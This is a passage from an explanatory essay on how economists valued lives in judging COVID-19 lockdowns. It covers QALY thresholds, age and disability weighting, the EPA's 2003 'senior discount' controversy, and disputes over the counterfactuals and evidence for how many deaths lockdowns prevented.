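Miles and his colleagues defended the NHS figure on grounds of consistency. Health officials use it to decide on treatments for cancer, heart disease and dementia, and lockdown was also meant to save lives. If the NHS turns down a drug that costs £50,000 per QALY, a government that pays £100,000 per QALY through lockdown treats a year of life as worth more when COVID-19 threatens it than when cancer does. They added that the figure doesn't reduce a person's worth to future earnings or spending.

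They also accepted that a value two or three times the NHS figure might be plausible, but argued against the £750,000 that the economist Richard Layard and his colleagues had put on a year of life, which is 25 times the NHS figure. If £750,000 were right, the NHS should be spending a huge share of national income, far more than voters in any country have chosen. People don't make up the difference themselves either, since private health spending in Britain is about 1.5% of GDP. This is a good argument against £750,000, but it helps much less in choosing between £30,000 and £60,000.

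The main argument against £30,000 is that NICE's range is meant for spending from a fixed health budget. The Office of Health Economics (2020), a research organisation, distinguishes thresholds of this kind, which are based on what the budget could buy for other patients, from thresholds based on what people are willing to pay for health, which assume that the health budget can grow or shrink to match.

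Most of the output lost in lockdown came from outside the NHS budget. A family that earned less because a restaurant closed, for example, had less to spend on holidays, clothes and rent. To judge whether that sacrifice was worthwhile, an analyst needs to know how much ordinary spending people would give up for better health. The Green Book's value, like the VSL, is meant to measure this and comes from surveys of what people would pay.

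The Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026) uses both ideas to assess a cut in what some drug companies pay back to the NHS. The department works out how many QALYs patients would lose because the NHS has less money, then multiplies that number by what society is willing to pay for a QALY. If the NHS can produce a QALY for less than society would pay for one, each pound lost from its budget does more than a pound's worth of harm.

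Under the same method, the QALYs saved by lockdown would be valued at the higher, willingness-to-pay figure. But lockdown also reduced tax revenue, and any resulting cut to the NHS budget would count as a cost greater than its face value. The share of the £198 billion affected depends on how far later governments protected health spending.

Appealing to consistency doesn't settle which standard to use. The Office of Health Economics (2021) points out that health departments often compare treatments by their cost per unit of health, while other departments put a money value on lives and may not adjust for health at all. Valuing a lockdown as the NHS values treatments is therefore inconsistent with how the government values road safety. NICE has also accepted costs above £30,000 per QALY in special cases, including the end-of-life treatments in the table.

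NICE settled on its range of £20,000 to £30,000 by judgment in its early years, when little evidence existed, rather than by measuring what other patients would lose. The recent increase didn't come from such measurements either. A minister confirmed to Parliament that it was part of the trade deal with the United States, according to Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs*. Miles and his colleagues are right that officials use £30,000, but its long use doesn't show that a year of life is worth that amount.

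A more basic objection is that neither figure suits a national emergency. In *Is the lockdown worth it?*, the economist Julian Jessop supported the lockdown and argued that nobody would have judged the Second World War by the rules for approving a new medicine. He thought people might pay much more to spare others "a ghastly end in a converted conference centre". Miles and his colleagues took the opposite view and wanted the government to "normalise" COVID-19, because its costs and risks were comparable to those of other serious diseases.

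The 2026 Green Book gives Jessop some support, since it warns that its values for life and health are not meant for "emergency or rescue contexts". But this warning covers the Treasury's own value per QALY, so supporters of lockdown can't use it to dismiss £30,000 and then rely on £60,000.

### The June 2020 decision and the value of waiting

According to the companion paper's abstract, a QALY would have to be worth between £220,000 and £3.7 million to justify lockdown. These figures are far above £45,000 because they concern a different decision, whether to keep strict restrictions for another 13 weeks from June 2020.

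About 1,230 people a week were dying with the virus at that point. Under the paper's assumptions, weekly deaths would fall by 30% each week under continued lockdown, to 13 by mid-September. If the government eased restrictions, deaths might fall by 10% a week, stay level or rise by 15% a week. Another 13 weeks of lockdown would cost about £200 billion, and easing was assumed to save £100 billion of that.

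In the worst case for easing, with deaths rising by 15% a week, there would be about 45,700 more deaths than under lockdown. In the best case, there would be about 5,400 more. The paper's two figures match these numbers if each death costs ten QALYs in the worst case and five in the best:

£100 billion ÷ (45,700 × 10) ≈ £220,000 per QALY

£100 billion ÷ (5,400 × 5) ≈ £3.7 million per QALY

Even in the worst case, about a tenth as many lives are at stake as in the most favourable case for the spring lockdown, while the cost is half as large.

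Adrian Kent, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, accepted £30,000 as a starting point but objected to the 13-week limit. Kent (2020) points out in *Counting the costs of COVID-19* that the calculation treats 13 deaths a week in mid-September and 7,572 deaths a week, still rising, as equally good outcomes. If deaths kept growing at that rate, another 300,000 people would die in the following 13 weeks. A new lockdown in mid-September would reduce that number to about 17,500. On the paper's own assumption that lockdown costs £100 billion more than easing, the switching value for this second period is only about £35,000 per QALY.

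The time limit can even produce contradictory advice. In an invented example that follows Kent's proof, 100 people died last week, and a week of lockdown costs as much as 100 deaths. Deaths grow by 5% a week without lockdown and halve each week with it. A government that looks only one week ahead doesn't lock down, because doing so would prevent just 55 deaths. It makes the same choice every week, since even in the tenth week lockdown would prevent only 85. A government that decides at the start for all ten weeks does lock down, because that would prevent about 1,220 deaths at a cost equivalent to 1,000. The weekly calculation goes wrong because it ignores how a lockdown this week reduces deaths in later weeks.

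Miles and his colleagues replied that low infection numbers were not obviously an advantage, because fewer people would have become immune, and without a vaccine a later easing could produce a bigger wave. Kent agreed that this mattered, but said it cancelled the benefit of waiting only if there was almost no chance of better treatment, a vaccine or safer behaviour.

By June 2020, doctors knew that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among some patients. By one estimate, it could have saved 4,000 to 5,000 lives in Britain if they had known this from the start. Kent assumed that researchers would find one such treatment every three months and that each would cut deaths by 8%. An infection in March 2021 would then be 22% less likely to kill than one at the start of the pandemic. Keeping people uninfected therefore preserves the chance to protect them better later, a benefit economists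 call option value.

Kent also complained that the calculation left out people who became ill and survived. A person with flu loses about 0.005 QALYs. He guessed that COVID-19 was twice as bad and lasted twice as long. Because infections far outnumber deaths, that comes to about 3 QALYs lost to illness for every death. Severe after-effects in 2% of cases might add another 10 QALYs per death. The companion paper does include some harm to survivors of intensive care, but only 0.3 QALYs per death.

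Kent called his numbers "crude guesses", and the result depends heavily on them. Adding 3 QALYs per death to the most favourable case for the spring lockdown lowers its switching value from £45,000 to about £35,000. Adding all 13 lowers it to about £20,000, at which point lockdown passes the NHS's own test.

Vaccines arrived sooner than many people expected. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, less than three months after the end of the 13-week calculation, and had reached around 30 million people by the end of March 2021. Many people who avoided infection in 2020 therefore avoided it until they had protection. This supports Kent's point about option value, although a decision in June 2020 has to be judged by what seemed likely then.

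This doesn't mean strict lockdown should have continued until the vaccines came. That would have meant at least two more 13-week periods, and by Miles's estimate each would have cost about £100 billion more than easing. The government eased restrictions that summer, and the worst case did not follow immediately. In July and August, each infected person infected slightly fewer than one other person on average, according to *How should the COVID restrictions in England be eased?* (Miles, Heald and Stedman, 2021). The second wave came later in the year.

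*Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* used a British model that assumed a vaccine in January 2021. Lockdown of any length had a negative net benefit if hospitals could treat everyone who needed care. If hospital capacity was limited, the average net benefit was positive for any lockdown that ended between November 2020 and October 2021. Miles and his colleagues thought the NHS had created enough beds for an epidemic with up to 200,000 excess deaths. Their most favourable case for lockdown involved 500,000 excess deaths, so hospitals would have run out of beds in that case.

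Vaccines also weaken the case for lockdown once most vulnerable people have had them. The 2021 study by Miles and his colleagues included the vaccination programme and compared the government's gradual easing that spring with lifting most restrictions in March. The slower plan cost about £437,000 for each year of life it saved. Across all the plans and assumptions they tried, the cost ranged from just under £50,000 to £1.3 million. Nearly all of that range is above the Green Book's value, so the choice between the two official figures matters much less to this finding than to the verdict on the spring of 2020.

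### The disability objection

At £30,000 per QALY, reducing the estimated loss per death from ten QALYs to five halves the value of preventing a death, from £300,000 to £150,000. Part of the reduction accounts for shorter life expectancy and part for lower quality of life in the remaining years. Disability advocates object to the second part. Suppose a lockdown gives two people ten more years each, and one has a disability that lowers her health score to 0.6. Her extra years count as 6 QALYs and the other person's as 10, so her survival is valued at £180,000 and the other person's at £300,000, even though she may value her life just as much.

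The source of the scores adds to the complaint. In NICE's method, patients describe their health on a questionnaire, but a sample of the general public rates how good or bad each state of health is. Most of the people in that sample don't have the condition they are rating, and they may imagine it as worse than it is for someone who has adapted to it. NICE plans to replace its current scores, but the new ones will still be based on the public's views.

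Defenders of QALYs usually reply that the method treats everyone alike. NICE's *The reference case* requires an extra QALY to have the same weight whoever receives it. Quality adjustment can also help disabled people, because it counts the benefit of treatments that relieve pain or restore movement without lengthening life.

The reply that every QALY counts equally works for treatments that improve health, but not for policies that keep people alive, because a year of a disabled person's life contains fewer QALYs and so still gets less weight. Measuring the benefits of lockdown in QALYs therefore makes protection look less worthwhile when the people at risk are mostly ill or disabled, even though nobody is choosing between a disabled person and someone else.

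One alternative is to count every added year of life in full and use health scores only for improvements in quality. The version with ten QALYs per death comes close to this, and the 2021 study also used unadjusted life-years. The drawback is that a year in severe pain then counts as much as a year in good health. *Annexe 3* (2020), a British government review, notes that people in surveys may value extra years of their own lives differently depending on how healthy they would be.

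American law limits the use of QALYs because of this objection. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids the health secretary to use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, will cover or pay for. It places a similar ban on the federally funded institute that compares treatments. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, officials who negotiate Medicare drug prices may not use research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services bars organisations it funds from denying or limiting care based on a measure that discounts added years of life because of disability.

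These laws apply to decisions about health care and coverage. They don't stop economists from using QALYs to judge a lockdown, and the same department still publishes a value per QALY for analysing regulations.

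## Whether an older person's death should count for less

Besides giving less weight to disabled people, quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) give less weight to old people, who have fewer years left to save. The lower weight for age affected most of the deaths in the pandemic. By 30 May 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 88,243 deaths from COVID-19, 80.7% of them among people aged 65 or over. Americans aged 85 or over made up 2% of the population but a third of the deaths.

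The wage studies behind most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) cover workers, so they include hardly anyone over 65. Economists who value COVID-19 deaths therefore have to apply a figure based on younger people to older ones. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, compared three ways of doing this. The problem isn't specific to COVID-19, since 75.4% of Americans who died of any cause in the same months were also 65 or over.

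### Three rules for age

The simplest rule gives every death the same value, and American agencies normally follow it. A second rule holds the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) constant, so a death counts for less the fewer years the person had left. Under a third, the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises in early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then declines, much as people's spending does over their lives.

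The second rule is easy to work through. Suppose the VSL is $10 million and comes from workers with 40 years left to live. For someone with nine years left, the calculation without discounting is:

$10 million ÷ 40 years = $250,000 per year

$250,000 × 9 years = $2.25 million

Discounting future years narrows the gap in value between the two deaths. At 3% a year, the worker's 40 years count as 23.1, and the older person's nine count as 7.8. Each discounted life-year is then worth about $433,000, which values the older person's death at $3.37 million. At 7%, that value rises to $4.89 million. Discounting reduces distant years the most, and only the younger person has those, so a higher rate increases the relative value of the older person's death here.

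Robinson and her co-authors applied a 3% rate and official survival tables to a VSL of $10.63 million, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) value for 2019. These are their values per death, in millions of dollars:

| Age at death | One VSL | Constant VSLY | Inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 10.63 | 12.64 | 5.38 |
| 35–44 | 10.63 | 10.63 | 10.63 |
| 55–64 | 10.63 | 7.54 | 8.15 |
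| 65–74 | 10.63 | 5.68 | 8.15 |
| 75–84 | 10.63 | 3.72 | 8.15 |
| 85 and over | 10.63 | 2.03 | 8.15 |
| Average COVID-19 death | 10.63 | 4.47 | 8.31 |

They then revalued the deaths prevented in three well-known American studies. Two were those of Thunström's team and of Greenstone and Nigam. The third, by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, estimated that a uniform lockdown would save 8.7 million lives at a cost of $2.15 trillion in lost output. The benefits, in trillions of dollars, come to:

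| Study | Cost | One VSL | Constant VSLY | Inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunström and colleagues | 7.2 | 13.16 | 5.54 | 10.30 |
| Greenstone and Nigam | not counted | 18.72 | 7.88 | 14.64 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 2.15 | 92.44 | 38.93 | 72.31 |

The benefits of Thunström's lockdown exceed its costs under the first and third rules, but fall short by about $1.7 trillion under the second. The constant VSLY also nearly reproduces the $7.9 trillion that Greenstone and Nigam got from their own age-varying VSL. The conclusion of Acemoglu's study holds under all of the rules, because each life saved costs about $247,000 and the lowest value any rule gives to preventing a death at 85 or over is eight times that. Age still matters to the choice of lockdown, because Acemoglu's team found that restrictions aimed at the older, high-risk groups did better than a uniform one.

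The inverted U has little evidence behind it at the ages when most of the deaths occurred, though it looks like a compromise between the other two rules. The economists Joseph Aldy and W. Kip Viscusi derived the curve from the wages of workers aged 18 to 62. Robinson and colleagues had to guess the value for older people, and assumed that it stays flat after 62. More than four-fifths of the deaths were in that older group, so their value rests on this assumption rather than on data from people their age.

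Aldy and Viscusi also drew two curves from the same data. The first compares workers of different ages, and it peaks at 39 and falls steeply. The second adjusts for year of birth, because older workers belong to generations with lower lifetime incomes, and it peaks at 46 and falls more gently. Robinson's team preferred the second because of this adjustment. The first would have given an average of $4.18 million per COVID-19 death, and the costs of the lockdown in Thunström's analysis would then have exceeded its benefits by about $2 trillion. Economists who agree on an inverted U can therefore still disagree about whether the lockdown was worth its cost, depending on which curve they use.

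A later calculation came out near the lower figure. *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America* (Silva, Goosby and Reid, 2023) put the loss at $9.82 trillion with one VSL for everybody, $4.85 trillion with a VSL that varied by age, and $4.38 trillion with a constant VSLY. Its age pattern came from the same wage study.

Robinson's team assumed that the people who died would otherwise have lived as long as others of their age, although 93% of the deaths had more than one recorded cause. If many victims were already frail, a constant VSLY would make their deaths count for still less. Counting the cost of illness, which most studies left out, would raise the estimated harm instead. In *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, Viscusi estimates that adjusting for life-years would roughly halve the cost of COVID-19 deaths, but that the cost of illness may be at least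 as large as that reduction. Adjusting for age while ignoring illness therefore corrects only the error that favours lockdown.

### What older people would pay

In principle, cost-benefit analysis needs no rule about age, because an analyst could find out what older people would pay to lower their own risk of dying. But studies that have tried to measure this disagree. Research on workers over 50 and their spouses found that the VSL stays level or rises with age. One survey of American adults of all ages suggested that it rises and then falls, while other studies found no clear relationship, or declines of very different sizes. In The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (2020), Robinson writes that values for the elderly may increase, decrease or stay the same.

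Theory doesn't settle the question either. An older person has fewer years to gain from safety, which should lower what she'd pay for it. But a constant VSLY also assumes that a year is worth the same to someone with five left as to someone with 50, and people usually value a thing more when they have little of it. Older people may also have savings to spend on safety. The US guidance of 2003 therefore tells agencies that report life-years to use a larger VSLY for senior citizens, though it doesn't specify how much larger.

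Giving older people a larger VSLY does not necessarily make their deaths count as much as younger people's. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, an agency values a year of life at $400,000 for people over 65, who have 15 years left, and at $200,000 for younger people, who have 40. The older person's death is then valued at $6 million and the younger person's at $8 million.

### The American "senior discount"

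The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once adjusted the VSL itself for age, but the attempt ended within a year. In February 2002 the George W. Bush administration proposed the Clear Skies Initiative, a plan to cut power plants' emissions by about 70%. EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2002) contains two estimates of the plan's benefits. The base estimate valued each prevented death at about $6 million, whatever the person's age. The alternative estimate used $3.7 million, the average from surveys alone, and reduced it by 37% to $2.3 million for people over 70.

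The 37% came from British surveys by the economist Michael Jones-Lee. In his 1989 results, a 70-year-old would pay 63% as much as a 40-year-old for the same cut in risk. In his 1993 results, it was 92%, which would have put the older person's value at $3.4 million. EPA chose the lower percentage "to show the maximum impact" of the adjustment. It also noted that the surveys had controlled for income but not wealth, so older people's savings might have raised what they offered to pay and hidden part of the effect of age.

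The $2.3 million was an intermediate figure. EPA then assumed that most people killed by air pollution, whatever their age, die five years early. To price those five years, it spread $3.7 million over the 35 years that a younger person could expect to live and $2.3 million over the ten that an older person could. This made each year worth $163,000 for the younger person and $258,000 for the older one. After an adjustment for rising incomes, most deaths at 65 or over were valued at $1.4 million in 2010 and most deaths below that age at $0.88 million. The analysis therefore valued most older people's deaths about 60% more highly than most younger people's, although it became notorious for discounting the old.

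The benefits for 2020 came to $96 billion in the base estimate and $14.2 billion in the alternative, against costs of $6.5 billion. Besides applying the 37% discount, the alternative counted fewer deaths, used a lower VSL for everyone and assumed that most victims lost only five years of life. These other changes account for most of the difference.

Hardly any of this reached the public. In April and May 2003 the EPA held hearings in six cities on how pollution affects older people, and protesters came with stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. One 67-year-old protester brought his 87-year-old mother in her wheelchair and asked what family would put a price on a grandparent's life. Opponents called the policy the "senior death discount".

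At the last hearing, on 7 May, EPA's administrator, Christie Whitman, announced that the agency would not use an age-adjusted analysis in its decisions. John Graham, the White House official who had championed the approach, said the government was dropping the discount because it relied on an old study. He continued to defend counting life-years, arguing that it can show the difference between a rule that gives old people five or ten more years and a rule that gives them one (Seelye and Tierney, 2003, *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies*).

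Congress then put the ban into law in its spending act for 2004, which barred agencies from using the act's funds for analyses that valued adults' deaths differently by age. The 2003 guidance also told agencies not to vary the VSL by age. The Biden administration replaced that guidance in 2023, but a White House order (2025) restored it.

Robinson thinks the public anger comes partly from a misunderstanding, because people take the VSL to be the value the government places on someone's life. The VSL does come from individuals' own choices, but that doesn't resolve the protesters' objection, because an official still decides to use it, and that decision makes a rule that mainly protects old people harder to justify on cost-benefit grounds. Robinson concedes that age adjustments raise a question of fairness even for people who understand them.

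### Age weights in the Global Burden of Disease studies

Public health researchers have weighted age much more openly. The Global Burden of Disease studies compare how much health people lose to different illnesses and injuries. They count in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and one DALY is a year of healthy life lost, through early death or through illness. In the first studies, researchers multiplied each lost year by a weight that depended on the age *x* at which the person would have lived it. The formula, which *Pulmonary impairment after tuberculosis and its contribution to TB burden* sets out, was:

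weight = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. The 0.04 fixes the age at which the weight peaks, which is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 years, and the 0.1658 scales the weights so that the world's total burden stays the same. The formula gives these values:

| Age | 5 | 25 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of one year | 0.68 | 1.52 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

A year at 25 therefore counted nearly three times as much as a year at 80. These weights favor the young more than a constant VSLY does, since a constant VSLY values every year equally regardless of age. With these weights, nine more years from age 80 count as 4.3 years, while 40 more years from age 40 count as 36.7. In the earlier example without discounting, the value placed on the older person's death would fall from $2.25 million to about $1.2 million.

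The weights were based on the claim that most societies place a higher social value on young adults. That claim describes what people think without showing that they are right, and it doesn't hold everywhere. *Assessing the disease burden of Yi people by years of life lost*, a study of a county in south-western China, left the weights out on the grounds that China traditionally values the years of children and the elderly.

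The 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study dropped the weights to make DALYs easier to calculate and interpret, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Since then, the study has counted every lost year the same, which is simpler but is just as much a value choice as weighting them was.

Some methods apply a much harsher age rule without an explicit formula. *The economic burden of COVID-19 premature mortality in Kuwait* compares a VSL with lost earnings, which are counted only up to age 65. Deaths at 65 or over made up two-thirds of the loss among Kuwaiti citizens under the VSL, but none of it under the earnings method.

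### Equal lives or equal years

Many people believe that everyone's life has the same worth, and conclude that every prevented death should count the same. A person who dies loses everything she had left, whether that was nine years or 40. But a policy can only delay a death. If the number of deaths is all that matters, then keeping someone alive for another month counts as much as keeping a child alive for another 80 years, and few people accept that.

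Counting life-years avoids this result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later held Graham's job, wrote that a programme that saves younger people is "better, along every dimension" than an otherwise identical one that saves older people. He did not think this slighted older people, because young people grow old and the rule favours everyone while they are young. But in June 2003, after Graham had recommended that federal agencies use life-years, Lisa Heinzerling of the Center for Progressive Regulation said that counting them devalues old people just as the senior discount did.

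Valuing every life equally and valuing every year of life equally can each be defended as equal treatment, but no method can do both unless everyone has the same number of years left. Suppose a health service can save either four people with nine years left each or one person with 40. Someone who counts lives would save the four, while someone who counts years would save the one, because 40 is more than the four people's combined 36. The money values conflict in the same way. If every death is valued at $10 million, a year is worth about $1.1 million for a person with nine left and $250,000 for a person with 40. If every year is valued at $250,000, the two deaths are valued at $2.25 million and $10 million.

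### Fair innings

The British economist Alan Williams argued that everyone is entitled to a fair innings, a normal span of life in reasonable health. The term comes from cricket, where an innings is a player's turn at bat. In his view, people who die before reaching that span have been cheated, while those who outlive it are living on borrowed time. A year gained by someone who would otherwise fall short should therefore count for more. Williams applied this to himself, and *One and done?* quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly".

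The fair innings argument can lead to different choices from counting years. Take a 30-year-old with an incurable illness and a healthy 80-year-old, each with nine years left. Preventing either death is worth the same under a constant VSLY, but under fair innings the 30-year-old has a much stronger claim.

Some of the bodies that advised hospitals on whom to treat first in 2020 used the fair innings idea. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of such guidelines, found it in the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society's, which used age only to decide between patients with similar clinical priority. The Canadian Medical Association made a similar suggestion, and Pakistan's bioethics committee listed five age bands. Belgium's bioethics committee rejected the idea, as did Spain's health ministry, which considered it a violation of equal human dignity. These guidelines dealt with patients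 competing for the same bed, whereas a lockdown sets old people's safety against other people's income and schooling. Someone could well accept fair innings for hospital beds and reject it for lockdowns.

According to *Is Public Health Environmentally Sustainable?*, several scholars have shown that all the other common principles of fair distribution also favour the young, other things being equal. The philosopher Ben Davies points out that other things often aren't equal. In *Healthcare Priorities* (2023), he argues that old people's lives have varied too much for fairness to justify giving them all low priority, partly because of injustices of race, class, gender and disability. A woman of 75 who has been poor and ill since childhood has not had as good a life as a neighbour of the same age who has been neither. Davies would keep a limited role for age for infants and children, since anyone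 who dies in childhood is clearly among the worst off.

A standard reply to the charge of discrimination is that everyone who is old was once young, whereas a person's race normally stays the same for life. A rule that favours the young can therefore treat all people alike over their whole lives. The American philosopher Norman Daniels adds that, under some conditions, prudent people planning for their whole lives would choose to spend more on reaching old age and less on extending it.

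The reply holds only if the same rule applies throughout a person's life. Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health*, stresses that fairness between age groups differs from fairness between generations, and that neither can be settled without the other. For example, if a government first adopts a preference for the young during a pandemic in 2020, people who are 80 that year are disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited from it. Health services that had long given priority to younger patients could better defend such a preference, but in 2004 the United States had banned age-based values for adult deaths.

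Fair innings has some public support. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that it best fitted people's answers in studies that gave them hypothetical choices. Proportional shortfall, which ranks patients by the share of their remaining healthy life that an illness will take, came second, and severity of illness came third. For a patient about to die, that share is 100% at any age, so proportional shortfall comes close to counting every death the same.

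Those answers were about a different question from the protests of 2003, though the two seem at odds. In the studies, people said who should come first when a health service can't help everyone. The protesters objected to a lower price on their own lives in an analysis of how much power companies should spend on cleaner air.

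## What lockdowns were compared with and which costs were counted

To use a price per death, whether or not it varies with age, an analyst must also know how many deaths lockdown prevented. That number depends on the counterfactual, the scenario without the policy. Imperial College's counterfactual for the United States and Britain assumed that nobody would change their behaviour. More realistically, frightened people would cancel dinners and work from home before any government told them to. These precautions would reduce deaths even without a lockdown, so the lockdown itself would prevent fewer. It would also be responsible for less of the slump, because restaurants would lose customers anyway.

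Suppose that in an invented country an epidemic kills 1 million people and costs $100 billion in lost output if nobody changes their behaviour. If people distance voluntarily, it kills 400,000 and costs $900 billion. With a lockdown, it kills 250,000 and costs $1,200 billion. An analyst can compare lockdown with unchanged behaviour or with voluntary distancing, or can carelessly use one for the deaths and the other for the costs:

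| Deaths compared with | Costs compared with | Deaths prevented | Cost of lockdown | Switching value per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged behaviour | Unchanged behaviour | 750,000 | $1,100 billion | $1.5 million |
| Voluntary distancing | Voluntary distancing | 150,000 | $300 billion | $2.0 million |
| Unchanged behaviour | Voluntary distancing | 750,000 | $300 billion | $0.4 million |
| Voluntary distancing | Unchanged behaviour | 150,000 | $1,100 billion | $7.3 million |

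The consistent comparisons give similar switching values here, but the mixed ones differ by a factor of 18. At Greenstone and Nigam's average of $4.5 million per death, lockdown passes the cost-benefit test in every row except the last.

Thunström's team compared distancing with no distancing for both deaths and costs. Its $5.2 trillion is therefore the net value of all distancing, including what people would have done without orders, and doesn't show whether the orders were worthwhile. In the case most favourable to lockdown, Miles and his colleagues measured deaths against unchanged behaviour but costs against voluntary distancing. Broughel and Kotrous also measured costs against voluntary distancing.

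### How much people changed without orders

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone location data on customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses to try to separate the effect of stay-at-home orders from the effect of fear. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and mid-April 2020. Orders tended to arrive just as deaths were rising and people were growing afraid. A simple comparison of weeks with and without an order suggests that the orders alone cut visits by at least half, but that estimate also includes the effect of fear.

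The two economists therefore compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but on opposite sides of a state or county line. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never did. Businesses on both sides of these lines lost most of their customers, and the orders accounted for only about 7 points of the 60-percentage-point drop.

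Other patterns in the data suggest that people stayed away out of fear. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect, fell further where more people had died, and fell most at the shops that had been busiest before the pandemic. Orders reduced visits by about 8%, and lifting them raised visits by about 5%, which didn't bring most customers back.

The study is an imperfect measure of economic damage. Someone who shops half as often but buys twice as much appears to have halved their spending, and the data leave out factories. The design also attributes to fear anything that affected both sides of a border equally, including any alarm that an order in Illinois caused in Iowa. Goolsbee and Syverson mention another study that attributed 60% of the fall in American employment to state policies, although that fall may have begun before the policies did. For Britain, an article on the Economics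 Observatory, a website that explains research to the public, cites several studies that found lockdowns did little or no extra economic harm after accounting for how common the virus was.

If legal orders caused the same share of Britain's slump as of the fall in American shop visits, the cost of the spring lockdown in Miles's calculation would drop from £198 billion to about £35 billion. With each prevented death valued at £300,000, the lockdown would have to prevent about 115,000 deaths to break even, instead of 660,000. But the order's benefit would shrink too. The fear that kept people out of shops also slowed the virus, so the order could have prevented fewer of the 500,000 deaths Imperial projected.

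### Whether legal orders reduced deaths

Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024) pooled the results of earlier research in a meta-analysis, *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, to estimate how many deaths compulsory rules had prevented in the spring of 2020. They included only studies that compared how deaths changed in places with different rules. This excluded forecasts like Imperial's and a well-known estimate that lockdowns saved three million lives in Europe. They argued that this estimate assumed voluntary distancing had no effect and so attributed every fall in transmission to government measures.

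Herby, Jonung and Hanke reached two main estimates. Studies that score the overall strictness of each country's rules implied that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2%, or about 1,700 deaths in England and Wales and 4,000 in the United States. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Lockdowns were a costly failure, finds new IEA book*, this estimate compares lockdowns with looser policies such as Sweden's. It therefore measures what strict rules added to mild ones, which is a third counterfactual. Adding up studies of particular measures gave a larger reduction of 10.7%. *Did lockdowns work?* puts that at about 23,000 deaths in Europe and 16,000 in the United States.

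Thunström's team had credited distancing with preventing 1.24 million American deaths, nearly 80 times as many. Part of the gap arises because that team looked beyond the spring, but most of it comes from the choice of comparison scenario. This gap in deaths prevented is much wider than the thirtyfold gap in the value the American studies assigned to each death.

Epidemiologists objected strongly to the meta-analysis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to an IEA report about COVID-19 lockdowns*, John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine complained that it left out most of the evidence and rated studies lower if they were not by social scientists. He also pointed out that people who die of COVID-19 do so about three weeks after infection, so deaths keep rising for weeks after a lockdown begins. Failing to account for this delay can make lockdowns appear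 to kill people. Edmunds said the study with the most weight in the analysis did not account for it.

His colleagues Adam Kucharski and Nick Davies questioned the results for individual measures. Mask mandates appeared to reduce deaths by 18.7% and stay-at-home orders by only 2.0%, yet meeting someone in a mask can't be safer than not meeting them at all. One possible explanation is that stay-at-home orders often came after shops and schools had closed. The 2.0% would then be the effect of the last step, and a poor guide to the effect of lockdown as a whole. The definition of lockdown causes a similar problem, because Herby and colleagues include any compulsory measure, even a rule about masks.

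Herby and colleagues defend their selection of studies by arguing that epidemic models assume how people behave instead of measuring it. They also doubt that governments locked down because deaths were already climbing, a pattern that would make lockdowns look useless even if they worked. No European country with more than 100,000 people had recorded more than one death per million on the day its rules became strict. To allow for delays, Herby and colleagues used the longest period each study covered.

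These are reasonable answers, but using a study's last week doesn't fix the problem if the study stopped too early. Comparing places also misses any effect that strict rules in one place had on people elsewhere. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, concluded from a wider range of evidence that restrictions can greatly reduce transmission. In *The Puzzling Royal Society Report on Covid-19*, Hanke, Herby and Jonung (2023) accused it of exaggerating. The pooled estimates are good evidence that the orders prevented far fewer deaths than a comparison with unchanged behaviour suggests, but weaker evidence that they prevented hardly any.

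### Models in which the epidemic and the economy affect each other

Some economists built voluntary behaviour into the epidemic model itself. Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt (2020), in *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, started from the SIR model that Thunström's team also used. In their version, people can catch the virus while shopping, while working or in other ways:

New infections = *a* × (spending by susceptible people × spending by infected people) + *b* × (hours worked by susceptible people × hours worked by infected people) + *c* × (number susceptible × number infected)

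The constants *a*, *b* and *c* set how easily the virus spreads in each way. At the start, shopping and work each account for a sixth of infections.

Each week then affects the next. As infections rise, going out becomes more dangerous, so susceptible people spend and work less. That deepens the recession but slows the virus, and as the danger recedes, people go out again. The simple version has unlimited hospital capacity. A fuller one lets the death rate rise when hospitals are crowded and includes the chance of a vaccine or treatment, though the results below are for the case in which neither arrives:

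| Version and scenario | Fall in consumption in the first year | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, nobody reacts to the virus | 0.7% | 1 million |
| Simple, people protect themselves | 4.7% | 880,000 |
| Fuller, people protect themselves | 7% | 1.3 million |
| Fuller, best containment policy | 22% | 860,000 |

Government action can still be justified when people protect themselves. Infected people who go to work don't bear the risk they impose on others, so without intervention people go out too much. The model represents containment as a tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone. The best policy in the model prevents nearly half a million deaths. Ending it early brings a brief recovery, followed by more infections and a second recession.

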